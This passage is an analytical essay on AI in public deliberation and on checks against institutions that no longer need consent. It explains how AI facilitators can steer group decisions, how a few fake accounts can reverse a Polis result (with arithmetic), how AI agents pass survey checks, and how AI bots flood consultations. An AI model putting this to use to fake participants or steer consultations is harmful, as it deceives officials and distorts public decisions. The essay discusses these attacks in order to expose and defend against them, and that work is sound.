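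The campaign was still seeking a formal place in the UN process on 31 July, when it issued recommendations for how the next dialogue could support a citizens' track. By September it was designing a toolkit for community assemblies. Its interim secretariat, Connected by Data, had earlier considered other ways to organise global deliberation. One option in its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) was an expert group with money to commission work from existing assemblies. For instance, a standing climate assembly could examine AI's environmental effects. This would be cheaper than building a global assembly, and a government may be obliged to reply to a local or national one.

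National governments can also hold assemblies on AI. Tang discussed the subject in an interview that Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, released on 7 October. Frazier (2026) observes in the introduction to *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that demand for regulation has surged, but that polls give only a broad idea of how people judge different proposals. Taiwan faced this problem in 2024, when criminals used AI to make fake advertisements in which famous people appeared to recommend investments. Most people wanted the advertisements to stop, but the government did not want to censor the internet.

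Tang says the digital ministry texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do. It then chose 447 people who matched the population to deliberate online at tables of ten. AI facilitated the discussions, and participants had to persuade the other nine people at their table before an idea could go further. That July, parliament passed a law requiring online platforms to verify advertisers' identities and remove fraudulent advertisements. Platforms that failed could have to compensate victims. Fighting fraud had been a government priority for years, so the assembly was not the only cause of the law, but it gave ministers evidence that the public would support strict duties for foreign technology companies.

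According to Tang, Taiwan has since made such assemblies its usual response to new AI risks, and for each type of risk it recruits people whom the systems have harmed. They might know things that a random sample would not, but choosing them makes the group less representative. The subjects have included information integrity and public bodies' use of AI, over which the Taiwanese government has clear authority. The government's main influence over the pace of frontier AI comes from TSMC's chips, and restricting their sale would endanger the American support that Taiwan's defence depends on.

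## How deliberative tools can be steered, flooded or used as cover

When Taiwan asked 447 people what to do about fraudulent advertisements, AI facilitated their discussions. An AI facilitator costs much less than a trained person, so one organiser can run hundreds of small groups at once. But the facilitator may influence what a group decides, even if its designers want it to be neutral. Outsiders can also interfere by adding fake participants. Organisers can replace people with predictions of what they would say, or consult them about a decision that is already final.

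### Facilitators that change the result

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested AI facilitators on 879 people who met online in groups of three to divide a budget among three charities. Each person proposed a split, discussed it with the others by text for five minutes, and then gave a final split. Every group did this three times, with new charities and different facilitation each time. The experiment paid $7,200 to the charities, and groups that agreed more had more influence over where it went.

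The first study, with 204 people, compared facilitators built on models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The second, with 675 people, used a single Google model and compared two versions of the facilitator, each with different instructions, against having no facilitator. One version mainly summarised the discussion, and the other stepped in when it detected a problem, such as the group agreeing before anyone had given a reason.

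The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they did change how people split the money. The share going to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the interventionist facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Nobody had told either of them to disfavour this charity. The transcripts suggest that facilitators often restated the splits people proposed, including unusual ones, which made those look like serious options. In a $10 million city budget, 5.5 percentage points would be $550,000.

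Participants preferred having a facilitator, and Parisi and colleagues report that participants also trusted the process more with one. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive. Yet members' message counts were about as unequal as before, and people sent slightly fewer messages, 14 per discussion instead of 15. In the first study, the facilitator people liked least was the one that wrote the least. An organiser who asked participants only whether they were satisfied would therefore have missed the steering.

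The evidence of steering is preliminary. The researchers had not planned this part of the analysis, and with nine charities and two facilitators, some differences would appear by chance, though rarely ones this strong. The study did not include human facilitators, who might steer groups just as much. Five minutes gives people little time to question a number. Many groups also agreed almost completely by the end, so there was little disagreement for a facilitator to resolve. The models were small and cheap, and dated from 2025. Stronger models might be better at staying neutral, but they might also be more persuasive.

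The second study needed 225 groups to detect these shifts. A town that holds one assembly of forty residents cannot know what they would have decided without the AI facilitator. Independent testers would therefore have to test many groups beforehand, with and without the facilitator, and compare their decisions as well as the participants' opinions of the process. Organisers could also publish the facilitator's instructions and use different models at different tables. This would make it harder for an organiser to steer the groups deliberately, although published instructions would not reveal a bias from the model's training.

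### How a few fake accounts can reverse a result

Polis gives higher scores to statements that every group supports. In the earlier example, statement X had 76 supporters in the group of 80 but only 4 in the group of 20. Statement Y scored much higher, with 56 supporters in the larger group and 15 in the smaller one.

Suppose someone who wants X to win creates twenty fake accounts. The accounts support X and reject Y but otherwise vote like the small group, so the software places them in it. The small group now appears to have 40 members, of whom 24 support X and 15 support Y. The score for X becomes 77/82 × 25/42, or 0.56, and the score for Y becomes 57/82 × 16/42, or 0.26.

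| | No fake accounts | Seven | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Statement Y | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Seven fake accounts in the small group would have been enough. The attacker would have needed 106 if the software had put them in the large group, because the rule gives members of a small group extra influence, including fake ones. These figures assume that the fake votes do not change how the software divides the real people. Simply counting supporters would not be safe either, because Y trails X by nine votes overall and ten fake supporters would put it ahead.

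### How easily AI can pass as a participant

Fake participants are now cheap. Political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that maintains a consistent personality throughout an online survey. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), adding between 10 and 52 fake responses, at five cents each, would have changed the predicted winner in seven major national polls before the 2024 American election. This is partly because the polls were close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a two-point lead is 30 people, so 31 extra responses for the other side would reverse it.

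Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine AI agents each complete a survey 40 times. The survey contained traps, such as instructions that only software would see. Every agent fell for at least one trap, but no single trap reliably caught them all. Two commercial agents could always be detected because they tried to paste text, which the free agents never did. The three free agents ran on one powerful home computer and cost nothing beyond electricity once it was set up.

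Written answers were the best way to tell these agents from people, but they are little help on Polis, where a participant can vote hundreds of times without writing anything. Organisers might still find suspicious patterns in an account's votes, since *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that AI use can show up across a person's whole set of answers as well as in individual ones.

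Researchers disagree about how many agents are already taking surveys. Andrew Gordon and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). They detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Amazon's MTurk, a marketplace for small online tasks, but in 1% or less on every other platform. Most of these agents looked like older kinds of bots rather than language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that two of the researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to survey participants and so benefits from a finding that agents are rare.

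*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), by Stephanie Chen and colleagues, found a bigger problem. Between 6% and 41% of online participants failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. Some of the difference between the two studies may come from what their tests measure, because careless people, or people who use a chatbot for help, might fail one test and pass another.

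Neither study provides much evidence about political consultations. Someone who fakes a survey response usually earns a small payment, and the risk of losing it may deter them. A company that could lose millions from a new rule has a far stronger motive to fake responses.

### Flooded consultations

Flooding can distort a public consultation even without sophisticated AI. In 2023, the British government asked the public about smoking and youth vaping, including a plan to restrict disposable vapes, and received 118,756 responses. The health department judged that 90,835 of them came from bots, according to a study by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore described in the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). About four in five of the remaining respondents supported the restrictions. If all of them answered that question,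 counting the suspected bots would have cut support to about one in five.

The suspicious responses were very crude, though some newspapers blamed AI. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that none contained written text and all but two answered only three questions, so a simple script could have produced them. The researchers could not check the department's classification themselves or find out who sent the responses. The department ignored the suspected bots and the ban went ahead, so the attack failed, but a version that used language models to vary its answers would have been much harder to spot.

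A European Union consultation on tobacco regulation raised a more awkward problem, because many of the respondents were probably real people. Two Dutch broadcasters ran more than 65,000 responses through an AI detector, which flagged 35% as AI-written. Among the 786 Dutch responses, it flagged 71%. According to Torbidoni (2026), in *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation*, the broadcasters linked most of the Dutch responses to a tool run by the tobacco company Philip Morris. Posters in tobacco shops directed customers to the tool, which offered about 50 ready-made responses, nearly all against stricter rules.

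Philip Morris replied that users could edit the text and decide for themselves whether to send it. This defence is reasonable up to a point, since campaign groups have long given supporters letters to sign, and a smoker who objects to a new rule has a right to say so. But when 10,000 people send the same letter, officials can see that it comes from one campaign. AI can write a different letter for each person, which makes an organised campaign look like thousands of people who reached the same view independently.

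### Identity checks and privacy

The most direct defence against fake accounts is to check who people are. In an open letter, Bradley, who runs Prolific, describes "bank-grade ID verification" and software that checks for non-human behaviour on every question. People may accept that for paid surveys, but it is a lot to ask of someone who wants to criticise the government, particularly if the government is running the consultation. An immigrant without legal status might have useful things to say about housing, but uploading a passport to take part would be risky.

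Even milder checks collect personal information. According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping* (2023), officials added IP addresses to the information that the vaping consultation collected. They gave no reason. An IP address can help to identify a person's internet connection, so it can reveal that thousands of responses came from one place, but it can also help to trace a single critic.

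Organisers could reduce the danger by separating the identity check from the vote, for example with blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum devised in the 1980s for electronic cash. A resident's device creates a random number and disguises it. An office checks the resident's identity and signs the disguised number without seeing the original. The device then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on the original number, and the resident uses the signed number to join the consultation. The organisers know that each signed number belongs to one real resident, but neither they nor the office can tell which one.

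A lottery also makes flooding harder. If a council mails single-use codes to randomly chosen addresses, an attacker cannot sign up a thousand times. But then nobody else can take part, and openness is one of the main attractions of tools like Polis. A council could run an open consultation alongside the invited one, and investigate if their results differ widely.

None of these methods would stop a real person from letting AI answer for them. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang et al., 2025), 34% of participants on a large online platform said they had used language models to answer open-ended survey questions. The study also found that model-written answers were more alike and more positive than human ones, especially when they described social groups. An organiser could verify every participant's identity and still receive thousands of opinions with much of their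 content coming from the same model.

### Predictions in place of people

Pew Research Center notes that some companies now ask AI what people would think instead of asking the people. Several deliberative tools also predict participants' views to a limited extent. The Habermas Machine, for instance, predicts how participants would rank its draft statements, but the participants then vote on the results and can reject them. A council that relied entirely on simulated residents would have no real residents to correct the simulation's mistakes.

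The evidence on how accurately AI can simulate survey respondents is mixed. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT play many Americans and rate how warmly they felt towards social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a real survey, but individual answers varied too little. The links between personal characteristics and opinions were often wrong, and the same instructions gave different results a few months later. The study used an early version of ChatGPT, so today's models may do better.

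Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They interviewed each participant for two hours and gave the transcript to a language model. The model then predicted the participant's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participant reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Because the method relies on these long interviews, the study does not show that a council can skip asking residents what they think.

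Whose views disappear depends partly on how the model makes its predictions. In the Polis example, 15 of the 20 people in the small group supported statement Y. If nothing in the data distinguishes the other five, a model that gives everyone the most likely answer will predict that all 20 support it. It would make the same mistake with the 24 people in the large group who did not support Y. The council would hear that all 100 residents supported Y, when 29 did not.

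A model could avoid this error by predicting that each member of the small group has a 75% chance of supporting Y. The total would then be right, but the council would still not learn why five people disagreed or hear the amendment that might have persuaded them.

Models can also misrepresent the groups they imitate. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson found in 2025 that when models answered as members of a demographic group, their responses often resembled what outsiders imagined the group would say, and varied less than the group's real answers. Models are especially likely to leave out people who are unusual within their group, such as a religious conservative who wants open borders, even though one purpose of deliberation is to let others hear from them.

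Simulation makes most sense for preparation. A council could use simulated residents to find confusing questions or predict objections, and then put the improved questions to real residents. If a tool predicts some of the votes in a consultation, the organisers should say how many. They should also test the tool by hiding some real votes from it and checking how well it predicts them in each group, because a tool that is accurate on average could easily be poor at predicting the votes of a small minority.

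### Consultation as cover

An institution can also run an honest consultation and use it mainly to make a decision look legitimate. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation for the American government, criticized this in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), calling it a form of tokenism to consult people without any assurance that officials would take account of their answers.

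The British government, for example, had promised the fullest public consultation before it decided to build new nuclear power stations. Greenpeace challenged the 2006 consultation in court, and in February 2007 a judge found it seriously flawed and unfair, partly because people had too little information about cost and nuclear waste. Tony Blair, then prime minister, said the ruling would affect the consultation but not the policy. The government consulted the public again and approved new nuclear power stations in January 2008.

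AI could make this kind of cover more convincing by making consultations cheap enough to repeat. Suppose a town is evenly divided over a data centre. If the council consults 40 randomly chosen residents, there is about a 13% chance that at least 24 of them (60%) will support it. If the council secretly holds ten such consultations, the chance that at least one will reach 60% support rises to about 76%. The council could then publish only that consultation, and all the votes in it would be genuine.

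Officials could also use AI summaries of public comments as cover for decisions they have already made. Weinberg imagines a state that receives 15,000 comments on health care from people split over whether to put rural clinics or urban hospitals first. An AI summary reports broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". A minister who had already chosen the hospitals could cite that as public support, and no participant could easily prove otherwise. Parisi and colleagues' results suggest that many participants might still feel that the process had included them.

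A government may reject the public's advice in good faith, so a more revealing test is to ask officials, before the consultation starts, which results would change their decision. If they cannot name any, there is little reason to hold the consultation. They could also publish in advance the questions, the number of planned consultations and the method of summarising the answers, so that they cannot choose the most convenient version afterwards. Weinberg recommends showing participants how the software classified their comments and letting them object to mistakes.

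English courts already require public bodies to consult while their proposals are still at a formative stage and to consider the responses conscientiously. The nuclear case shows that even when a court makes a government repeat a consultation, it cannot easily make ministers open to persuasion.

### Tools that depend on AI companies

Public bodies that run consultations rarely build their own tools. Weinberg warns that a few AI companies and specialist software firms control most of what AI-assisted deliberation needs. These suppliers can raise prices, withdraw a product or change how it works, and their public customers often lack the staff to check the software. According to Weinberg, public bodies routinely give up their right to audit it or exercise that right poorly.

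A tool's output can also change because its underlying model changes. Fortune (2025) described an MIT study which found that the traits chatbots associated with each candidate shifted during the 2024 American election. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent". News coverage may explain this, and a chatbot that ignored the news would not be much use. But if a council used the same chatbot to summarise comments in June and again in October, the council might mistake a change in the model for a change in public opinion.

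The conflict of interest is greatest when the subject is AI. The facilitators in Parisi and colleagues' second study ran on Google's models, and Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine. To their credit, these researchers published results unflattering to their own technology. Even so, a citizens' assembly on whether to limit Google's data centres should not depend on Google to summarise the arguments. Choosing OpenAI or Anthropic instead would hardly help, because they would also have a stake in the answer.

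Public bodies could instead run an open-weight model on their own computers and keep the same version throughout a consultation. The company that made it could not change or withdraw that copy, and outsiders could repeat the analysis. The model may still have biases from its training, so it would help to compare its summaries with those from another company's model and have people read a random sample of the original comments. For a town with a few hundred comments, it may be simpler for someone to read them all.

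## Whether deliberation can restrain an institution that does not need consent

Even a deliberation that nobody has rigged produces only a judgment. Forty residents can recommend that a data centre use less water, but they cannot make it do so. Institutions have usually acted on such recommendations because they agreed with them or because they risked losing votes, staff or revenue by ignoring them. If AI did the work that people now do, institutions would risk much less by ignoring people.

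Supporters of deliberation often say it can "neutralise" power, as the political scientist Samuel Bagg noted in *Can deliberation neutralise power?* (2015). Tiago Peixoto is more sceptical in *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025). He describes a "bootstrap problem", in which people often need power to redistribute it. He also argues that institutions welcome deliberation more readily the less it threatens them, so citizens may discuss cycle lanes while officials and companies settle transport contracts among themselves. Taiwan's government fit this pattern, using vTaiwan for questions about the digital economy but not for pensions.

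### How a judgment could bind

A law could require an institution to act on the result of a deliberation, or at least to respond to it, as East Belgium's parliament must. Such a law is useful only if the institution cannot repeal it alone, courts will enforce it, and officials will obey the courts. Automation mainly threatens the last of these conditions. Judges rely on clerks, bailiffs and police officers to put their rulings into effect. If AI systems controlled by the government replaced these people, the government could lose a case and ignore the ruling.

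A recommendation could also trigger a referendum. Before British Columbia's citizens' assembly met in 2004, the government promised to let voters decide on any new electoral system the assembly proposed. In 2005, 57.7% of voters supported the proposal, but the government had required 60%, so the old system stayed. A politician who defies a referendum has to defy millions of voters rather than a small panel. But money can sway the vote. Bagg's *Two Fallacies of Democratic Design* gives the example of Proposition 22, which deprived gig workers of labour rights. Californians approved it after technology companies spent $205 million on the campaign. Automation would not stop people voting, but somebody would still have to make the government accept the result.

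Even without legal force, a deliberation could show people how many others share their view. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people who might join a riot. One would start it alone, another would join once one person had, another once two had, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the person who would join after one other needs two instead, nobody joins the first rioter, although the crowd is almost identical.

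A trusted estimate of how many people object to a policy could have a similarly large effect, because people would learn from it that they would not be alone in protesting. But a ruler who controlled the news could keep them from hearing the result or believing it. Protests also restrain a ruler only if they can disrupt something he needs, or if his police hesitate to attack the protesters.

Soldiers, officials and engineers who doubt an order could cite a public judgment as grounds for refusing it. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and the company let it expire. A considered public judgment might have strengthened their case, or weakened it if citizens had approved of the work.

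Staff become unable to refuse in this way as machines replace them. Refusal may be most effective now at AI companies, which still need researchers who are hard to replace. But AI already writes most of these companies' code, so their employees could lose their influence sooner than nurses or electricians do.

### Making it cheaper to act together

Peixoto complains that supporters of deliberation have worked out how thousands of people could reason together, but not how to make institutions face consequences for ignoring them. He points out that Rosa Parks had influence because she refused to comply with segregation, and would have wasted her time on a randomly chosen panel about it. He wants organised campaigns to take their aims from deliberation, and imagines AI tools that would make those campaigns cheaper to run.

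One tool would follow legislative calendars, lobbying and the news to find moments when pressure could change a decision. A group might learn from it that 5,000 more calls to legislators by Wednesday would raise an amendment's chance of passing from 32% to 47%. Another tool would record people's calls, donations and canvassing, so that each person could see that others were doing their share. AI could also find unlikely allies, such as food campaigners and environmentalists who both want to change farm subsidies.

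Peixoto stresses that none of these tools exists at scale, and expects that the institutions they threaten would probably deploy similar ones first. The British government already has software called Parlex that predicts how members of parliament will respond to a proposal. Peixoto's premise that governments respond to the rich rather than the majority relies partly on Gilens's research, which Enns has since challenged.

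His best historical example is the telephone. In the early 1960s, civil rights organisers in the American South often had to place long-distance calls through white operators, many of whom refused to connect the calls or listened in. The organisers paid a fixed monthly fee for lines that let them dial directly, and used them to report violence and coordinate their response. The FBI tapped the movement's phones, but the lines were still valuable because the organisers decided who could use them and what to do with the information.

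A record of everyone's contributions to a campaign would be just as useful to a government looking for the organisers. Peixoto suggests protecting people with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could show 5,000 people had made a call without revealing who they were. He also worries that people who simply follow a program's instructions will not learn to organise, and that their movement will fade when the prompts stop.

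A more basic limit is that better coordination could prolong people's influence but could not replace the work on which it depends. In the earlier example of the ruler and the pensions, coordination would raise the share of the revenue from work that people can withhold. If that share rises from a half to three-quarters, the ruler grants a concession costing 15 until the revenue falls to 20, rather than 30. But when work yields only 10, even a strike that everyone joins destroys only 10, so the ruler refuses.

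People can also withhold money. In the interview *Samuel Bagg on Resisting State Capture*, from Democracy in Question?, Bagg mentions debtors who refuse to repay and tenants who refuse to pay rent. These tactics could still work after strikes no longer did, but only while lenders and landlords still earned much of their income from ordinary people.

### Whether assemblies should make binding decisions

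Most assemblies can only advise. Vrydagh (2020), in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, notes growing calls to give them more power. Landemore makes one of the most ambitious cases for this in *Open Democracy* (2020), arguing that citizens chosen by lottery could make laws. She argues that a lottery would open power to everyone, rather than favouring people with money, confidence and connections as elections do. She also thinks that a varied group will notice aspects of a problem that a more uniform group of politicians would miss. The wider public could contribute ideas to the assembly online, propose laws and demand a vote on laws they disliked.

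Binding authority would solve part of the French problem, because a president could not quietly weaken proposals that were already law. But an assembly that passed a law against a government's wishes would still rely on the same courts and officials to enforce it as an elected parliament does.

Lafont objects that people outside the assembly would have to obey its decisions blindly. In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, she grants that government by rotating groups of randomly chosen citizens might treat everyone as equals and make good decisions, but says the other citizens would still lack democratic control because they could not tell whether the decisions rested on reasons they could accept. She would rather use assemblies to inform public debate and challenge the majority's opinion. Oregon has sometimes done something similar since 2010, with a panel of randomly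 chosen voters studying a ballot measure and the state printing the panel's findings in the pamphlet that goes to every voter.

Defenders of binding assemblies reply that most people in every large democracy are expected to defer to a few representatives. Members chosen by lottery soon return to ordinary life under the laws they made, and they can explain their reasons in public. Ancient Athens also required officials chosen by lottery to account for their conduct when they left office. These are real forms of accountability, but voters cannot threaten to remove someone who will serve only once.

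Bagg's *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* argues that ordinary people are able to judge political questions but that lawmaking is the wrong task for them. Legislators have to weigh roads against hospitals and decide which problems to discuss at all. Learning to do this independently would take years, during which assembly members would form factions and acquire careers to protect. Shorter terms would leave them dependent on the people who brief them, whom powerful interests would then try to capture. Limiting each assembly to one subject would not help much, because someone else would have to set priorities between subjects.

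Elected politicians are also open to capture. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero therefore favours choosing legislators by lottery, with measures to protect them from capture. But Boston Review's *Lottocracy* points out that the same measures might protect elected legislators just as well.

AI strengthens Bagg's objection. A company with much better AI than anyone else could study a few hundred legislators, supply much of their evidence and find the most persuasive case for each group. It would be harder to win over a whole electorate unnoticed. Lafont's approach therefore seems safer against a powerful institution, although it is slower and depends on a public debate that AI might also distort.

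### Citizens as overseers

Bagg instead proposes that randomly chosen citizens check particular decisions for signs that officials favoured a private interest over the public interest. Service on a "citizen oversight jury" would be compulsory and last a few days or weeks. Jurors would hear opposing advocates, as in a trial, and answer a yes-or-no question under a standard set in advance. A jury reviewing a defence contract might need proof beyond reasonable doubt that the winner had manipulated officials. For a merger, showing harm to the public interest, including a dangerous concentration of power, might be enough.

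In *Sortition needs to become part of mainstream U.S. political discourse*, Schulson and Bagg (2019) suggest that a jury automatically review any decision by the US Federal Trade Commission to approve a merger worth more than $1 billion. The jury could approve the merger, reject it or send it back to the commission.

A company cannot influence a fair lottery, and jurors have no official careers that it could advance with a later job offer. It could still try bribes or threats, but the authorities can detect these more easily than an unspoken hope of a future job. Compulsory service also avoids the low acceptance rates of ordinary assemblies, which are one of four problems that Spada and Peixoto (2025) identify in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*.

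*Constituency juries* makes a related proposal, in which randomly chosen residents would regularly question their elected representative and could impose sanctions. This would give citizens some power over a legislator between elections.

An oversight jury might have changed the outcome in the story of Apex AI, in which nobody could refute the forecast that blocking a merger would wreck the economy. A rival company or an independent economist could have challenged the forecast in front of jurors who owed Apex nothing. But the jury would have needed a legal right to see the council's secret evidence, and Apex's opponents would have needed AI as good as the council's.

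Bagg's most serious worry is that another body with a veto could block useful reforms. That risk is smaller if juries review only mergers and contracts. If they also reviewed safety rules, an AI company could use the juries to delay regulation.

Bagg does not expect juries alone to restrain the powerful. Participation can even help companies and governments hide their influence behind a democratic appearance. American law has required public participation in many environmental decisions since 1970, but Bagg argues that agencies and their corporate allies now largely use it to secure compliance and protect themselves from lawsuits. He has more faith in organisations that ordinary people control, and calls labour unions the only force in the past 200 years that has effectively resisted the wealthy over a long period. But unions depend on the ability to strike, which AI could weaken.

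### How other checks compare

Separation of powers gives one institution the authority to stop another, and it can work quickly. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, soldiers entered the National Assembly, but legislators voted against the declaration within about three hours. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, attributed the legislators' success partly to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly. A citizens' assembly could not have acted that quickly. The legislators might also have failed to vote in time if obedient robots had taken the soldiers' place.

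Competition law can stop a company from becoming so important that a government dares not oppose it, but it is slow. The US government sued Google over its dominance in internet search in October 2020. In August 2024 a judge found that the company had acted illegally, and in September 2025 the judge decided on remedies. By then, chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. A jury would add another step to such a case, but it would be independent of officials who might want to please the company.

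Outside audits can reveal whether an AI system has hidden loyalties, which citizens could not discover through discussion. 80,000 Hours considers such audits promising, but they need someone to act on the findings. Giving the findings to a standing citizens' council as well as the government would make them harder to suppress.

AI systems that put the law above their owners' orders could replace some of the restraint that human staff provide. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, especially when the agents work for governments. If developers succeeded, this check would suit heavy automation best because it would be built into the systems that had replaced people. But it would not stop harmful orders that were legal, and whoever controlled the training could remove it.

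Courts, legislatures and opposition parties also need access to strong AI, or they will not be able to test a government's forecasts or answer its lawyers in time. But better analysis does not give a court the power to enforce its rulings, and these bodies would probably buy their AI from the same few companies.

Deliberation could contribute most to these checks where they involve a choice of values. A robot designed to obey the law needs a rule for whose interpretation to follow when a president and a court disagree. Politicians have an interest in the answer, so a citizens' assembly could recommend a rule, and the legislature could enact it after a public debate. Later changes to a military AI's instructions could require approval from a judge and a citizen jury, and auditors could confirm that the systems contain the approved version. A ruler would find it harder to change the instructions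 secretly if the judge, jury and auditors all had to cooperate.

### How early deliberation must begin

Deliberation is least useful against a sudden seizure of power, because an assembly needs months and a coup may take hours. Once a coup has begun, soldiers and officials can only rely on rules and judgments that already exist. Citizens could help beforehand by insisting that no single person command the armed forces' AI. That rule would have to be in force before robots replaced the people who might refuse to join a coup, because afterwards the commander would have little reason to accept it.

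Public deliberation could better restrain an institution that bypasses the public lawfully than one that openly breaks the law, since an institution that still claims to obey the law would find it awkward to ignore a jury's verdict or a binding referendum. People would need the right to a jury or referendum before important decisions moved into secret bodies and before the government came to rely on one company for its forecasts, which in the Apex story means before 2029.

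When people lose influence gradually, they have the most time to respond but the least warning. Suppose the state's revenue from work starts at 80 and falls by 5 a year. After nine years, when that revenue is 35, the ruler in the earlier example still grants a concession costing 15. From the tenth year, the ruler has no financial reason to grant it. If it takes eight years to add a right to binding referendums to the constitution, campaigners must start within about a year, while the government is still granting most of what people ask for.

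Peixoto thinks deliberation should concentrate on the rules that determine whether governments listen to the public at all, such as those on lobbying, voting and media ownership. A government that still needed its people might accept such limits, and might keep to them after it stopped needing its people, out of habit or respect for the law. Men kept the vote after mass armies disappeared, but this is weak evidence that such limits would last, because governments still needed those men as workers and taxpayers.
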